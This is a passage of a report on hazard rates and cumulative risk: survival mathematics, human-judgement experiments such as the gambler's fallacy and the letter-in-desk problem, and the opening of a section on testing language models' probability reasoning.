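# Do language model agents reason correctly about hazards that accumulate over time

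## Constant, rising and falling hazards

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long an event takes to happen, such as a death, a disk failure, or a patient waking from a coma. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, traces it to the London life table that John Graunt published in 1662, and to Edmond Halley, who used a similar table three decades later to price annuities. Engineers apply the same mathematics to machines. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, traces reliability theory to the companies that insured ships and lives in the nineteenth century.

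The central quantity in the field is the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. For some events this chance stays the same however long one has waited. For others it rises, as when a bearing wears, or falls, as when the badly made units in a batch fail early and leave the sound ones running. A month without an incident can therefore mean that the risk is unchanged, that it has risen, or that the system is safer than assumed.

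An agent here is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools instead of only answering a question. People now give agents work in which waiting matters, such as planning a long project or watching a server overnight. No published study seems to have directly tested whether agents can tell constant, rising and falling hazards apart, by giving them hazards of known, contrasting shapes and scoring their reasoning, so most of the evidence in later sections is indirect. The mathematics is settled and gives the correct answer once the hazard is specified, but it doesn't predict what an agent or person will do.

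### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

Write T for the time of the event, counted from an agreed start. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has still not happened by time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

It starts at 1 and can only go down. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate at which the units still running at time t fail in the next instant:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t) = −d/dt ln S(t)

Here f(t) is the probability density of T, and dividing by S(t) takes the units that have already failed out of the reckoning. NIST compares the hazard with a speedometer reading: 45 miles an hour at this instant, and perhaps something else at the next. Adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and a short formula links it to survival:

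H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du,  S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Willeke (2016), in *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities*, derives the link between hazard and survival by dividing time into short slices of length Δt. The chance of surviving one slice is 1 − h·Δt, and the chance of surviving all of them is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and for small x the logarithm of 1 − x is very nearly −x. As the slices shrink, the sum becomes the integral of −h, which is −H(t).

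H(t) is not a probability and can pass 1. As Chen points out, S and H can each move in only one direction, while h is free to rise and fall. Chen also insists on a precise "time 0", which sounds like pedantry until two people measure the age of the same machine from different events and report opposite trends. (This has happened with hard disks; see below.)

### Three machines after 100 quiet days

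Suppose someone has described three machines, A, B and C, as each failing "about 1% a day", and each has now run for 100 days without a failure.

Machine A has a constant hazard of 1% a day, whatever its age. From day zero, its chance of surviving 100 days is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so its chance of failing within 100 days is 63.4%. In general, the chance of at least one failure in N steps is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In continuous time with a constant rate λ, H(t) is λt and S(t) is exp(−λt), which gives the exponential distribution, the only one with a constant rate. NIST works an example with λ = 0.01 an hour and finds that 63.2% of units fail by 100 hours. This differs from 63.4% only because machine A's hazard is applied in daily steps rather than continuously.

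After machine A has survived its 100 days, its risk tomorrow is still 1%. The chance of surviving another t days, given survival to day s, is S(s + t) / S(s). For the exponential distribution this is exp(−λ(s + t)) / exp(−λs), which simplifies to exp(−λt), the same as for a new machine. This is why statisticians call a constant hazard memoryless. The expected remaining life is also still 100 days, as it was when the machine was new.

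A "100-year flood" is a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, as the American Geosciences Institute's *What a 100-Year Flood Actually Means* explains. That chance is the same every year, whatever happened the year before. Someone who thinks a valley is due for a flood only because it has gone 60 years without one commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an independent event becomes more likely because it has not happened lately. A homeowner who stays in that valley for 30 years does, however, face a 26% chance of at least one such flood.

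The word "accumulate" hides this difference. Cumulative risk, the probability of at least one event over a whole period, grows with the length of the period even when the hazard is perfectly constant. With wear, the hazard itself grows. Machine A accumulates risk only in the sense that a longer future contains more chances to fail. Its past has added nothing, and the 63.4% was a statement about 100 days that are now over. (The next 100 days carry a fresh 63.4%.)

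Machine B wears out. The usual model for this is the Weibull distribution:

h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1),  H(t) = (t/η)^k

The hazard falls with time when the Weibull shape, k, is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the distribution is the exponential again. The characteristic life, η, is the age by which 63.2% of units have failed, whatever the shape. *Knowledge Informed Machine Learning using a Weibull-based Loss Function* (von Hahn and Mechefske, 2022) uses a shape of 2 for ball bearings and 1.5 for roller bearings when there are too few failures to estimate k.

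Machine B has a shape of 2, so its hazard grows in proportion to its age. Its η is 99.75 days, which makes its risk over the first 100 days 63.4%, the same as machine A's. If it survives to day 100, its cumulative hazard over the next day is (101² − 100²) / 99.75², or 0.0202, so its risk that day is about 2.0%, compared with 0.01% on day one. Its expected remaining life is then about 38 days, compared with 100 for machine A. "About 1% a day" is still a fair description of both machines over the first 100 days, because their average hazards over that period are identical.

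Both machines had the same 36.6% chance of producing 100 uneventful days, so an observer with only that log cannot tell which machine it came from, however well they reason. They would need other information, such as what the machine is made of, how similar units have behaved, and when in their lives those units failed.

A hazard can also rise without wear. *Outlines of a multiple trace theory of temporal preparation* (Los, Kruijne and Meeter, 2014) describes reaction-time experiments in which a signal comes at one of four equally likely moments after a warning. The hazard is 1/4 at the first moment. If the signal has not yet come, the hazard is 1/3 at the second moment, 1/2 at the third and 1 at the last. It rises because fewer possible moments remain. A person who feels more and more sure that the signal is about to come is therefore right, but much the same feeling misleads a gambler at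 a roulette wheel, where each spin is independent of the earlier ones.

Machine C has a constant hazard, like machine A, but its value is unknown, and the 1% is a best guess. A gamma distribution over possible rates is a convenient way to express such a guess, and NIST describes it as the standard choice for an unknown failure rate when lifetimes are exponential. The distribution has two parameters, a shape *a* and an exposure *b*, and its mean is *a*/*b*. They can be read roughly as a record of *a* failures in *b* days. Updating the guess means adding the new failures to *a* and the new running time to *b*. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, use this rule to estimate how far each model of hard drive at the storage company Backblaze departs from a common failure curve.

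If machine C starts with a = 1 and b = 100 days, its mean failure rate is 1% a day. After 100 days with no failures, a is still 1 and b is 200, so tomorrow's risk has halved to 0.5%. The more that was known beforehand, the less those days should lower the estimate. If the original 1% had been based on ten failures in 1,000 days, another 100 days without a failure would have lowered it only to about 0.9%. If the rate were known for certain, it would not change at all, and machine C would be the same as machine A.

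| | Machine A: constant, known | Machine B: rising, shape 2 | Machine C: constant, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on day one | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Risk over the first 100 days, seen from day zero | 63.4% | 63.4% | 50% |
| Risk tomorrow, after 100 quiet days | 1% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Risk over the next 30 days | 26% | 50% | 13% |

Machine C's figure is 50% and machine A's is 63.4%, although both begin at 1% a day. Machine C's is lower because some of the rates it might have are very low, which makes long survival much more likely than it would be at the average rate.

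Frequent events can also be evidence that a rate is higher than assumed. To show that a 100-year flood can recur soon, the American Geosciences Institute illustrates a decade with such floods in 2017, 2019 and 2022. At 1% a year, three or more floods would occur in only about one in 9,000 decades, so residents of a town with that record would have good reason to doubt the 1% estimate.

### Why a mixed fleet seems to improve with age

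The arithmetic of machine C also applies to a fleet of machines whose failure rates are known but differ. Suppose half of a fleet of 1,000 machines are weak, with a constant 1.9% risk of failure a day, and half are strong, with a constant 0.1% risk. On day one, the fleet's failure rate is 1% a day. By day 100, about 73 of the weak machines and about 452 of the strong ones are still running, and the fleet's rate has dropped to 0.35% a day. By day 200 it is 0.15%. The fleet's rate falls because most of the weak machines have failed, even though each machine's own risk stays the same.

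*A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) explains that this holds for any two groups with constant but unequal rates, with the rate for the mixture falling steadily toward the lower of the two. Demographers find the same effect in early death. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) reworks a standard model of mortality over the lifespan so that each individual carries a random number of "clocks", each clock rings at a constant rate, and the first ring is fatal. Individuals with many clocks tend to die sooner, so the population's hazard of early death falls even though each individual's hazard stays constant.

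The classic engineering example is Frank Proschan's study of air conditioner failures on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft, which Lindqvist (2007) recounts in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*. Proschan found no significant trend within individual planes. When he pooled the intervals between failures from all the planes, a test sensitive to a falling failure rate rejected a single constant rate (p = 0.007). He explained this by proposing that each plane had its own constant rate. A later fit to the same data also found that the planes differed, but it showed a slight rise in the failure rate as the systems aged (p = 0.022). The pooled intervals therefore suggested that the systems were improving when they may have been getting slightly worse.

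The lower risk in a mixed fleet is real for someone who picks a surviving machine at random and cannot tell which kind it is, and a bet at the old 1% would lose money. But the fall is misleading if read as the effect of age on a single machine. A falling curve alone cannot show whether each machine's risk is falling or the mix of survivors is changing. Distinguishing the two requires repeated failures from the same unit, or several units known to be alike. The same problem arises with data on how an agent's success rate changes during a task.

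### The bathtub curve, and why a mean time is not a lifetime

Engineers often join the three shapes end to end in a curve that looks like the side view of a bathtub. The failure rate of a population starts high and falls over weeks or months as defective units drop out, stays roughly level for most of the useful life, and then climbs as materials wear. The Weibull shape parameter goes from below 1 to about 1 to above 1.

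The records from Backblaze are large enough to show the whole curve. Amer and Long follow 504,624 drives from April 2013 to June 2026, with 31,881 failures. Dividing failures by running time in each age band gives a rate of about 29% a year in the first three days of use, 1.0% a year late in the first year, and 2.7% a year at ages six to seven. That is a bathtub, though one with a sloping floor and hardly any level stretch. (After that age the rate comes down again, on much thinner data.)

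Whether the curve describes any particular drive is much less clear. Amer and Long fitted separate Weibull curves to the 21 drive models with the most failures, and the shapes ranged from 0.57 to 4.04. They also tested a fixed bathtub curve common in storage simulations, and it predicted 2.4 times as many failures as occurred. Even for the whole fleet, the result depends on the year. A single Weibull curve fitted year by year has a shape close to 1 from 2015 to 2021 and between 1.35 and 1.57 from 2022 on, as the fleet aged. An analyst with excellent data in 2019 could have reported a constant hazard and been unable to tell from that figure that the shape would later increase.

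Manufacturers usually state reliability as a mean time to failure, or as a mean time between failures (MTBF) for things that people repair. At a constant hazard λ, this is 1/λ, but readers mistake it for a lifetime. Schroeder and Gibson (2007), in *Disk Failures in the Real World*, studied about 100,000 disks whose datasheets gave mean times of 1,000,000 hours or more. That is 114 years, for a product with a lifetime of about five. At a constant hazard, 1,000,000 hours amounts to a failure rate of about 0.9% a year. This is a reasonable way to read the mean time while the disks are young, but the mean time doesn't show when they will wear out.

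Willeke calculates that if a particle accelerator with 100,000 essential components can tolerate an interruption about every 40 hours, each component must have a mean time between failures of 4 million hours, or more than 450 years. This requirement concerns how rarely a power supply, for example, fails while it is in good order, and nobody expects one to run for 450 years. Where the hazard is constant throughout a unit's life, 63% of units fail before reaching the mean. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer has a mean time to failure of 30 months and therefore a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission.

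Disks also show that a hazard can rise or fall depending on where time is measured from. According to Amer and Long, Schroeder and Gibson found that replacement rates rose steadily as drives aged, yet a much-quoted Weibull fit from the same study has a shape of 0.7 to 0.8, which means a falling hazard. These results are compatible because the rising rate is measured against the age of the drives, whereas the fit describes the time between successive replacements anywhere in a large system, so its shape doesn't show how disks age.

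### Four mistakes

Four possible mistakes here matter for the rest of the report, and we can use the three machines to show how large each one is.

Treating a constant hazard as rising means estimating tomorrow's risk for machine A at above 1% because the machine has run for so long. The best-known cause of this mistake is the gambler's fallacy. Another is assuming that the machine wears out when it does not, which is an error about the machine rather than about chance.

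An observer who treats machine B's rising hazard as constant will estimate a 1% risk for tomorrow when the correct figure is 2%, and a 26% risk over the next 30 days when the correct figure is 50%. The mistake is easy to make in good faith, because the observer has learned that the past does not affect independent events and applies that lesson to a case where it does not hold.

Planners can ignore cumulative risk whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling. If a planner decides that machine A's 1% daily chance of failure is small and schedules a year of unattended running, they have accepted a 97% chance of at least one failure. Adding up the daily chances is a cruder mistake. It does little harm over a few days, but it gives 30% after a month, when the correct figure is 26%, and more than 100% soon after day 100.

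An agent that still estimates machine C's unknown rate at 1% after 100 days without trouble has failed to learn from those days, because the evidence now supports 0.5%.

These mistakes push estimates in opposite directions, which makes them hard to detect from an agent's answers alone. An agent that always lowers its estimate after a quiet spell will look sensible on machine C and do badly on machine B. One that always applies the rule "past events do not affect future ones" will get machine A right and the other two wrong. To distinguish understanding from habit, a test must include at least two kinds of hazard, give enough information about each to determine the answer, and check that the estimates move in different directions. Experiments on human judgement, which have a much longer history than tests of agents, seldom do all of this either.

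## What experiments show about human judgement

Most experiments on how people judge repeated chances use coins, roulette wheels and other devices whose odds never change. The gambler's fallacy is the best-known result. Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, proposed an explanation for it. People expect a short run of random events to look like a long one, so they think six tosses of a fair coin ought to contain about three heads. After four heads in a row, tails seems likely because it would help to restore the balance. (The law of large numbers is a real theorem about very long runs. Nothing like it holds for six tosses, hence the title.)

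### One belief, two opposite errors

Rabin (2002), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, turned the idea into a model. Tosses of a coin are like draws from an urn when someone puts each ball back before drawing again. Rabin's believer imagines that the ball stays out. If the urn holds five balls marked heads and five marked tails, a head on the first draw leaves five tails among nine balls, so the believer puts the chance of tails next at 56%. (In the model the urn fills up again after every second draw, which keeps the algebra simple.)

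The same belief produces the opposite error when the believer doesn't know the rate. Suppose a fund manager may be average, beating the market in half of all years, or good, beating it in three-quarters, and the believer treats years as draws without replacement from an urn of four balls. An average manager has two winning years in a row with probability 1/4, but the believer calculates 2/4 × 1/3, or 1/6. For a good manager the true probability is 9/16, and the believer's is 1/2. Two winning years therefore favour "good" over "average" by 2.25 to 1, but the believer thinks they favour it by 3 to 1. Even if every manager is average, a quarter of them will have two winning years. The believer expects only a sixth to do so by luck, and concludes that some managers are good. In basketball this is known as the hot hand, the belief that a player who has just scored several times is more likely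 to score again.

Someone who thinks this way will worry more after each quiet day on machine A from the previous section, whose constant rate is known. On machine C, whose rate is unknown, the same person will overestimate how strongly quiet days indicate safety. Their estimate for machine C moves in the right direction, so the mistake shows only in how far it moves.

The fallacy also appears in professional work. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, who all make long series of decisions. Asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one, regardless of the merits of the case. Across the three professions, the tendency was stronger after longer streaks, and weaker among experienced people and when accuracy mattered more to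 them. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue think the gambler's fallacy fits the evidence better than the alternative that judges compare each applicant with the last, which could produce similar behaviour.

Tasks with coins or roulette wheels can reveal the gambler's fallacy, but a perfect score on them doesn't show that someone can recognise a rising hazard.

### Does a "100-year flood" sound overdue?

Polatel (2026), writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers, says that engineers speak in probabilities but the public hears schedules, so many people take "100-year flood" to mean one flood a century, followed by a long period of safety. This is like drawing from Rabin's urn when it holds one ball for a flood and 99 for dry years. After 60 dry years, 40 balls remain, and the chance of a flood next year seems to be 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If the 1% estimate is right and the years are independent, the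 chance is still 1%.

Polatel offers this as an engineer's complaint, without data. The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* describes two experiments on the phrase "10-year flood" by Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington. Their results apply to "100-year flood" only by analogy.

In the first study, 243 students each saw one of three pictures of an imaginary creek. One labelled flood levels by return period (the average time between floods of that size), one by the percent chance in a year, and one only with the letters A, B and C. Some students in each group read that a flood had reached the 10-year, 10% or A mark last year. The rest read that the last such flood was 10 years ago. All of them marked a line without numbers to show how likely they thought another such flood was, and the researchers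 converted the marks into probabilities.

Students who saw return periods rated a flood as more likely when the last one was 10 years ago than when it was last year, which the researchers call the "flood is due" effect. Students who saw only letters did the reverse. The date of the last flood made the least difference to students who saw percentages. The same pattern appeared in a second survey of 803 people online, with a larger "flood is due" effect among those who saw return periods.

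The American Meteorological Society's account also treats the result for the letters as a bias, which seems a little harsh. Nobody had told those participants how often a flood reached level A. If one reached it last year, that is some evidence that such floods are common, just as a failure on machine C would be evidence of a high rate. Their estimates moved in a reasonable direction, though perhaps too far. This defence is much weaker when participants are told the return period is 10 years, because that gives them the rate.

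"10-year flood" and "10% a year" describe the same hazard, so the participants who thought a flood was due were responding to the wording. Participants who saw the percentage also tended to exaggerate the risk, though less than the others. They were not significantly less concerned for the people living by the creek, which matters to forecasters who worry that a small percentage will lead people to dismiss the danger.

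A flood with a 10% chance of happening each year does not reliably happen once a decade. About 35% of decades contain no such flood, and only 39% contain exactly one.

### The letter in the desk

Drawing balls from an urn without putting them back is the right model for some situations. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a geneticist who expected that if his dean phoned one morning, it would be between 10 and 11. He was inspecting flies he had put to sleep with ether, and they would wake up and escape if he was interrupted. By 10:30 the phone had not rung. He thought it less and less likely that the dean would call, yet he grew more and more nervous about putting the next bottle of flies to sleep.

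The standard version of the problem shows that both feelings were right. There is an 80% chance that your assistant put a letter in your desk, and it is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. You search the drawers one at a time and have found nothing so far. The problem is to work out the chance that the letter is in the desk, and the chance that it is in the next drawer, given what you have searched.

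The easiest solution is to imagine ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers and two somewhere outside the desk. Each empty drawer removes one place. After four empty drawers, six places remain and four of them are drawers, so the chance that the letter is in the desk is 4/6, and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/6. In general, let L₀ be the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number already searched. If the letter is in the desk, the chance of i empty drawers is (n − i)/n, and if it is elsewhere, they are certain to be empty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

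Lᵢ = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀),  Sᵢ = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

where Lᵢ is the chance that the letter is in the desk at all and Sᵢ the chance that it is in the next drawer. Sᵢ is a hazard rate in discrete steps, and it rises as the search goes on.

Falk and colleagues also consider a searcher who forgets which drawers they have tried and may open the same one again. The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer then falls with each failure, because each failure still makes it more likely that the letter is outside the desk but no longer narrows down which drawer could hold it. The last column of the table gives these chances for the same desk.

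| Failed tries so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer | Next try succeeds, for a forgetful searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 (80%) | 1/10 (10%) | 10% |
| 1 | 7/9 (78%) | 1/9 (11%) | 9.7% |
| 4 | 4/6 (67%) | 1/6 (17%) | 8.8% |
| 7 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) | 7.6% |

The hazard thus rises if the searcher remembers which drawers were empty and falls otherwise. The desk, the 80% and the run of failures are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the streak gives the right answer in both.

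The experiment had 61 participants, 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 high-school students. It paired the desk problem with an equivalent one about a bus. Tourists arrive at a stop at 11:30 p.m., knowing that 60% of the city's routes still run. If theirs does, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. The chance that it comes at all falls from 6/10 to 5/9, 3/7 and 1/5 after 5, 15 and 25 minutes without a bus, while the chance that it comes in the next five minutes rises from 1/10 to 1/9, 1/7 and 1/5. Each participant answered one question about the whole search or wait and one about the next step, one with the desk story and the other with the bus story. They gave numbers for one question and only the direction of change for the other.

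Thirty-five of the 61 participants gave a falling chance for the whole search, and 27 gave a rising chance for the next step. Only 12 did both, and nobody got all the numbers right. The result was similar in an earlier pilot with different stories, where eight of 42 law students in Jerusalem got both directions right.

In about two-thirds of the answers, participants held one quantity fixed. Some kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% throughout, which made the chance for the next drawer rise to 11%, 20% and finally 80%, when the correct last figure is 33%. Others kept each drawer at 10%, which made the chance for the whole desk fall to 70%, 40% and 10%. Each shortcut happens to get the direction of one change right. Of the 27 people who correctly said that the chance for the next step rises, 11 also said that the overall chance stays the same, and these 11 would have received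 full credit on a test of the next step alone.

### When the lesson about coins misleads

Some participants answered incorrectly because they were trying to avoid the gambler's fallacy. One compared the desk to a lottery, in which the chance of winning stays the same however often you play. Another, who answered a later version of the problem, wrote "I was almost fooled" before explaining that empty drawers don't change the statistics. A third mentioned the sex of babies, where a run of boys doesn't change the chance that the next baby will be a boy.

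All the participants had studied some introductory statistics. Falk and colleagues suggest that such teaching relies on coins, births and lotteries, and that students then apply the lesson to cases where past failures do carry information. This seems plausible, and the participants' written explanations support it. But the study had no comparison group without a statistics course, so it can't show how much of the error the teaching caused. Falk and colleagues also suggest, more broadly, that people treat a probability as a fixed property of the desk, like its colour, so they see no reason to revise it.

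People did better when the problem was easier to picture. One student, not counted among the 61, had solved both problems by imagining two extra places where the letter could be. Falk and colleagues then wrote those places into the problem. In their revised version, the letter is certainly in a desk with ten drawers, but two are locked and the assistant has gone home with the keys. The arithmetic is the same as in the original. In a first survey, 18 of 54 people answered this version correctly. In a second, with 109 people who each answered both questions, 44% were right about the chance that the letter was in one of the unlocked drawers, and 67% were right about the chance that it was in the next drawer.

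All 54 people in the first survey and all 109 in the second got the bus problem wrong, although 68 of the 109 had just solved the matching question about drawers. Falk and colleagues think the reason is that the locked drawers have no natural counterpart at a bus stop. There would be a counterpart if the bus were certain to arrive between 11:30 and 12:20 and the tourists left at midnight, but the story gives no hint of this. The 40% refers to routes that have stopped running, so waiting past midnight would not help.

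So a good description can help people answer one problem correctly without teaching them a method they use on the next. People also struggle with a simpler bus problem. Teigen and Keren (2007), in *Waiting for the bus*, asked about a bus that leaves early on 10% of days and is more than ten minutes late on another 10%. A passenger arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. The bus has either left early or is running late, and these are equally likely, so the passenger has a 50% chance of catching it. Most people said 10% or 90%, and the error persisted across 16 versions of the task.

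### A minefield with constant risk

Many people in the desk problem held a probability fixed when they should have revised it, but holding it fixed would be correct in a minefield with a constant hazard. Zhang, Paily and Maloney (2015), in *Decision from Models*, asked 17 participants to choose between paths across a virtual minefield in which every centimetre carried about an 8% risk. A longer path paid more if the participant got across, and hitting a mine paid nothing. Participants first made 160 choices with feedback, then 600 without it. The later choices used new combinations of length and reward, so participants could not rely on remembering how a particular path had turned out.

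The researchers inferred how steeply each person discounted longer paths from their choices, without asking for a probability, and compared the result with nine models. A constant hazard gave the best fit for 12 of the 17 people, but their rates were too high by a median factor of 3.5. On a 10-centimetre path, a rate of 0.08 per centimetre gives a 45% chance of getting across, and 3.5 times that rate gives about 6%.

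Some of this excess may reflect a dislike of gambling. A person who knows the odds exactly but prefers a small, safe reward to a large, risky one will also choose short paths. Zhang, Paily and Maloney allowed for this by using utility functions in which extra money adds less and less value. With the most sharply curved function they tried, the median overestimate fell to a factor of 2.4, which is still large after 160 rounds of feedback.

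The participants had also been told that the mines lay at random, which more or less told them that the hazard was constant. A person who always assumes constant risk would have done just as well. The study shows that people can use a constant hazard consistently across hundreds of new choices once they have reason to expect one, but it can't show whether they would have noticed if the mines had become denser towards the far side.

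### Adding up a small yearly risk

People also misjudge constant hazards when asked about the risk over a whole period. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) gives the example of two blood-pressure drugs, one that harms 1% of users in a year and another that harms 3%. Over ten years the risks are 10% and 26%, although the difference between the yearly risks looks negligible.

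In experiments by Doyle (1997), participants imagined a house with a 0.5% chance a year of damage from a natural hazard and estimated its risk over periods from one month to 50 years. When Doyle asked for the chance of damage at least once, 16% of participants gave estimates that did not rise steadily with the length of the period. The figure was 28% when the question was about contraceptive failure. Most participants calculated something, but none used the correct method. The most common approach was to multiply the yearly chance by the number of years. For the house, this gives 25% over 50 years, close to the correct answer of 22%. At higher yearly rates, the result can exceed 100%. Some participants accepted such results, while others abandoned the method because of them.

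The mistakes were more common when Doyle asked for the chance of avoiding the event, which is 100% minus the chance of it happening at least once. The chance of avoiding it must fall as the period grows, but 25% of participants in the natural-hazard version and 50% in the contraceptive version gave estimates that did not fall steadily. An earlier study of contraceptives by Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990) also found that only half of the participants realised that this chance would fall.

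An average estimate can hide opposite errors. When De La Maza, Davis and colleagues asked people about floods for *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices* (2019), one group severely underestimated the cumulative risk and the other moderately overestimated it. Doyle's results suggest a possible reason. If the yearly risk is 1%, the risk over 30 years is 26%. A person who gives the yearly figure for any period would answer 1%, and a person who multiplies it by the number of years would answer 30%. De La Maza and colleagues also found that the underestimators took more risks when choosing insurance.

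In that study, people made better estimates and choices when they were told the risk over the relevant period instead of the yearly chance. This remedy is simple, but it does the calculation for them. McCloy and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning itself by wording problems so that people could focus on the relevant subset of cases, and estimates became more accurate. Using "80 out of 100 people" or "80%" in the problem made no reliable difference. The locked drawers also helped by showing people which possibilities to count.

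Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes online experiments in which participants chose repeatedly between paying a small, certain amount, like an insurance premium, and taking a 1% chance of a much larger loss. After each round, they saw whether the loss had occurred. Participants who read the risk stated as a chance over many years were more willing to keep paying, and the effect did not fade with experience. It was weak, though, unless the multi-year figure was large enough to get people's attention.

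### What people learn by waiting

Animals can learn how a hazard changes over time without having it described to them. McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, cite a 1968 experiment by Catania and Reynolds in which pigeons pecked for food. The pigeons' pecking rate followed the chance of a reward, whether that chance rose, stayed constant or fell over time. Similarly, people in the reaction-time experiments described in the previous section respond faster the later the signal comes, as one would expect if they were tracking the rising hazard.

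McGuire and Kable tested whether people also use such knowledge in decisions. They had 40 visitors to a New Jersey shopping mall each spend ten minutes at a laptop. A light on the screen went out after a random delay, and the participant then earned 15 cents. At any moment before that, the participant could take one cent instead and start again with a new light.

For half of the participants, the delay was equally likely to be anything up to 12 seconds. The hazard of a reward then rises with waiting, since anyone who has waited eight seconds will have the money within four more, and the best policy is never to quit. The other participants faced a mixture of short and very long delays, with half of the rewards coming within 3.6 seconds and a quarter taking between 15.9 and 90 seconds. The hazard then falls with waiting, and the best policy is to give up after a few seconds at most. The best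 policy in each group would earn about $11.25 over the session.

Over the first 11 seconds of a delay, the median participant with the rising hazard was willing to wait 9.7 seconds on average, and the median participant with the falling hazard 3.3 seconds. The groups began to differ within about the first minute. Median earnings were $10.69 under the rising hazard and $7.29 under the falling one. A person could have done perfectly under the rising hazard by waiting every time, without learning anything, so the evidence of learning is the shorter waiting times in the falling-hazard group. Those participants learned to quit, but they still missed about a third of the money. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because they had to sit through a few long delays to find out that such delays existed.

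In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017) gave the same people two kinds of delay in alternating blocks, each with a different colour of token, so the results can't be explained by one group being more patient than another. Among the 48 people in the analysis, quitting was about three times as likely under the falling hazard (a ratio of 3.05, with a 95% interval of 2.89 to 3.22). Fung and colleagues attribute the difference to the slightly higher earnings available in those blocks, which meant that people gave up more by waiting. The experiment can't separate the effect of earnings from the effect of the hazard's shape, because both changed together. A sweet drink with calories also made people quit sooner than water did under both kinds of delay, so willingness to wait is a rather imprecise measure of what people believe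 about the delay.

Waiting tasks concern good events and leave out the constant hazard. The Angling Risk Task, a fishing game, comes closer to the test proposed at the end of the previous section. Each ordinary fish earns money, but catching a blue fish ends the round and loses the money. According to Millisecond's *User Manual* for a computer version, the risk rises with each catch if the player keeps the fish, because the blue fish makes up a larger share of those left in the lake. If the player throws the fish back, the risk stays constant. In *Catch and Spawn* (2026), Güney, Kapadia and colleagues added a version in which the risk falls, and had 272 people play all three versions.

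When the players knew the odds, they fished more in the lake where the risk was falling than in the other two. When they did not know the odds, they were more cautious overall and responded little to the falling risk. This seems to conflict with the shopping-mall result, where people learned about a falling hazard from experience alone. One difference is that waiting for a reward takes only time, whereas a fishing trip can end in a loss, so a cautious player may stop before seeing that the later casts are safer. The study also measured how often people fished, not what they thought the odds were, and a player who estimates the odds correctly but dislikes risk may behave the same as one who has not noticed the change.

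People's sense that a flood is "due" largely disappears when the same flood is described with a percentage. Stating the risk over several years corrects much of the error about cumulative risk. Locked drawers help people judge a rising hazard, but only for the problem at hand. People learn from experience roughly when to wait and when to give up, but they still misjudge the size of the risk. After 160 rounds of feedback, the median participant in the minefield task still acted as if the risk were 3.5 times its true size, or 2.4 times with the largest allowance for dislike of gambling. Experienced judges are less prone to the gambler's fallacy but still commit it.

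Living with a rare risk can push people's judgement in the opposite direction from reading about it. Participants who read about a 10-year flood thought it more likely after a long gap, whereas homeowners, according to Chicago Booth, take flood insurance less seriously with each year that passes without a flood. If the stated risk is reliable, both groups are wrong, but if it is only a rough guess, the homeowners are partly right. Homeowners get very little practice at telling these cases apart. In the shopping mall, people could watch dozens of delays end within ten minutes, but a homeowner with a 1% yearly flood risk has a 74% chance of seeing no flood in 30 years.

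## Language models tested with questions and random sequences

Researchers can ask a language model the classic questions about coins almost unchanged. A language model writes by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and it gives every candidate a probability. With many models, researchers can also read these probabilities to see what the model predicts without asking it a question, which they can't do with a person.

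A gambler's fallacy could therefore show up in three places. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads four times in a row. The fallacy is in the model's stated answer if it says the chance of tails next is above 50%. It is in the next-token probabilities if the model, given the four heads as text to continue, assigns tails a higher probability than heads. The fallacy can also show up in sequences the model writes itself, such as 20 coin flips. A fair coin switches between heads and tails half the time, and a model that treats tails as due after heads will switch more often.

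These measures can disagree for reasons that have little to do with how a model reasons about chance. A stated answer may only repeat a common textbook lesson. Next-token probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue, and people who write about dice usually make up the rolls. An author who has just written that a die landed on 4 will probably choose another number for the next roll. A model that predicts authors well will therefore give 4 a lower probability than a fair die would, even if it can explain that rolls are independent. When a model writes its own sequence of coin flips, it isn't predicting a real coin. Switching too often between heads and tails shows that its idea of a random sequence is wrong. In people, this error goes together with the gambler's fallacy, but in a model it may not.

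### Coin flips that alternate too often

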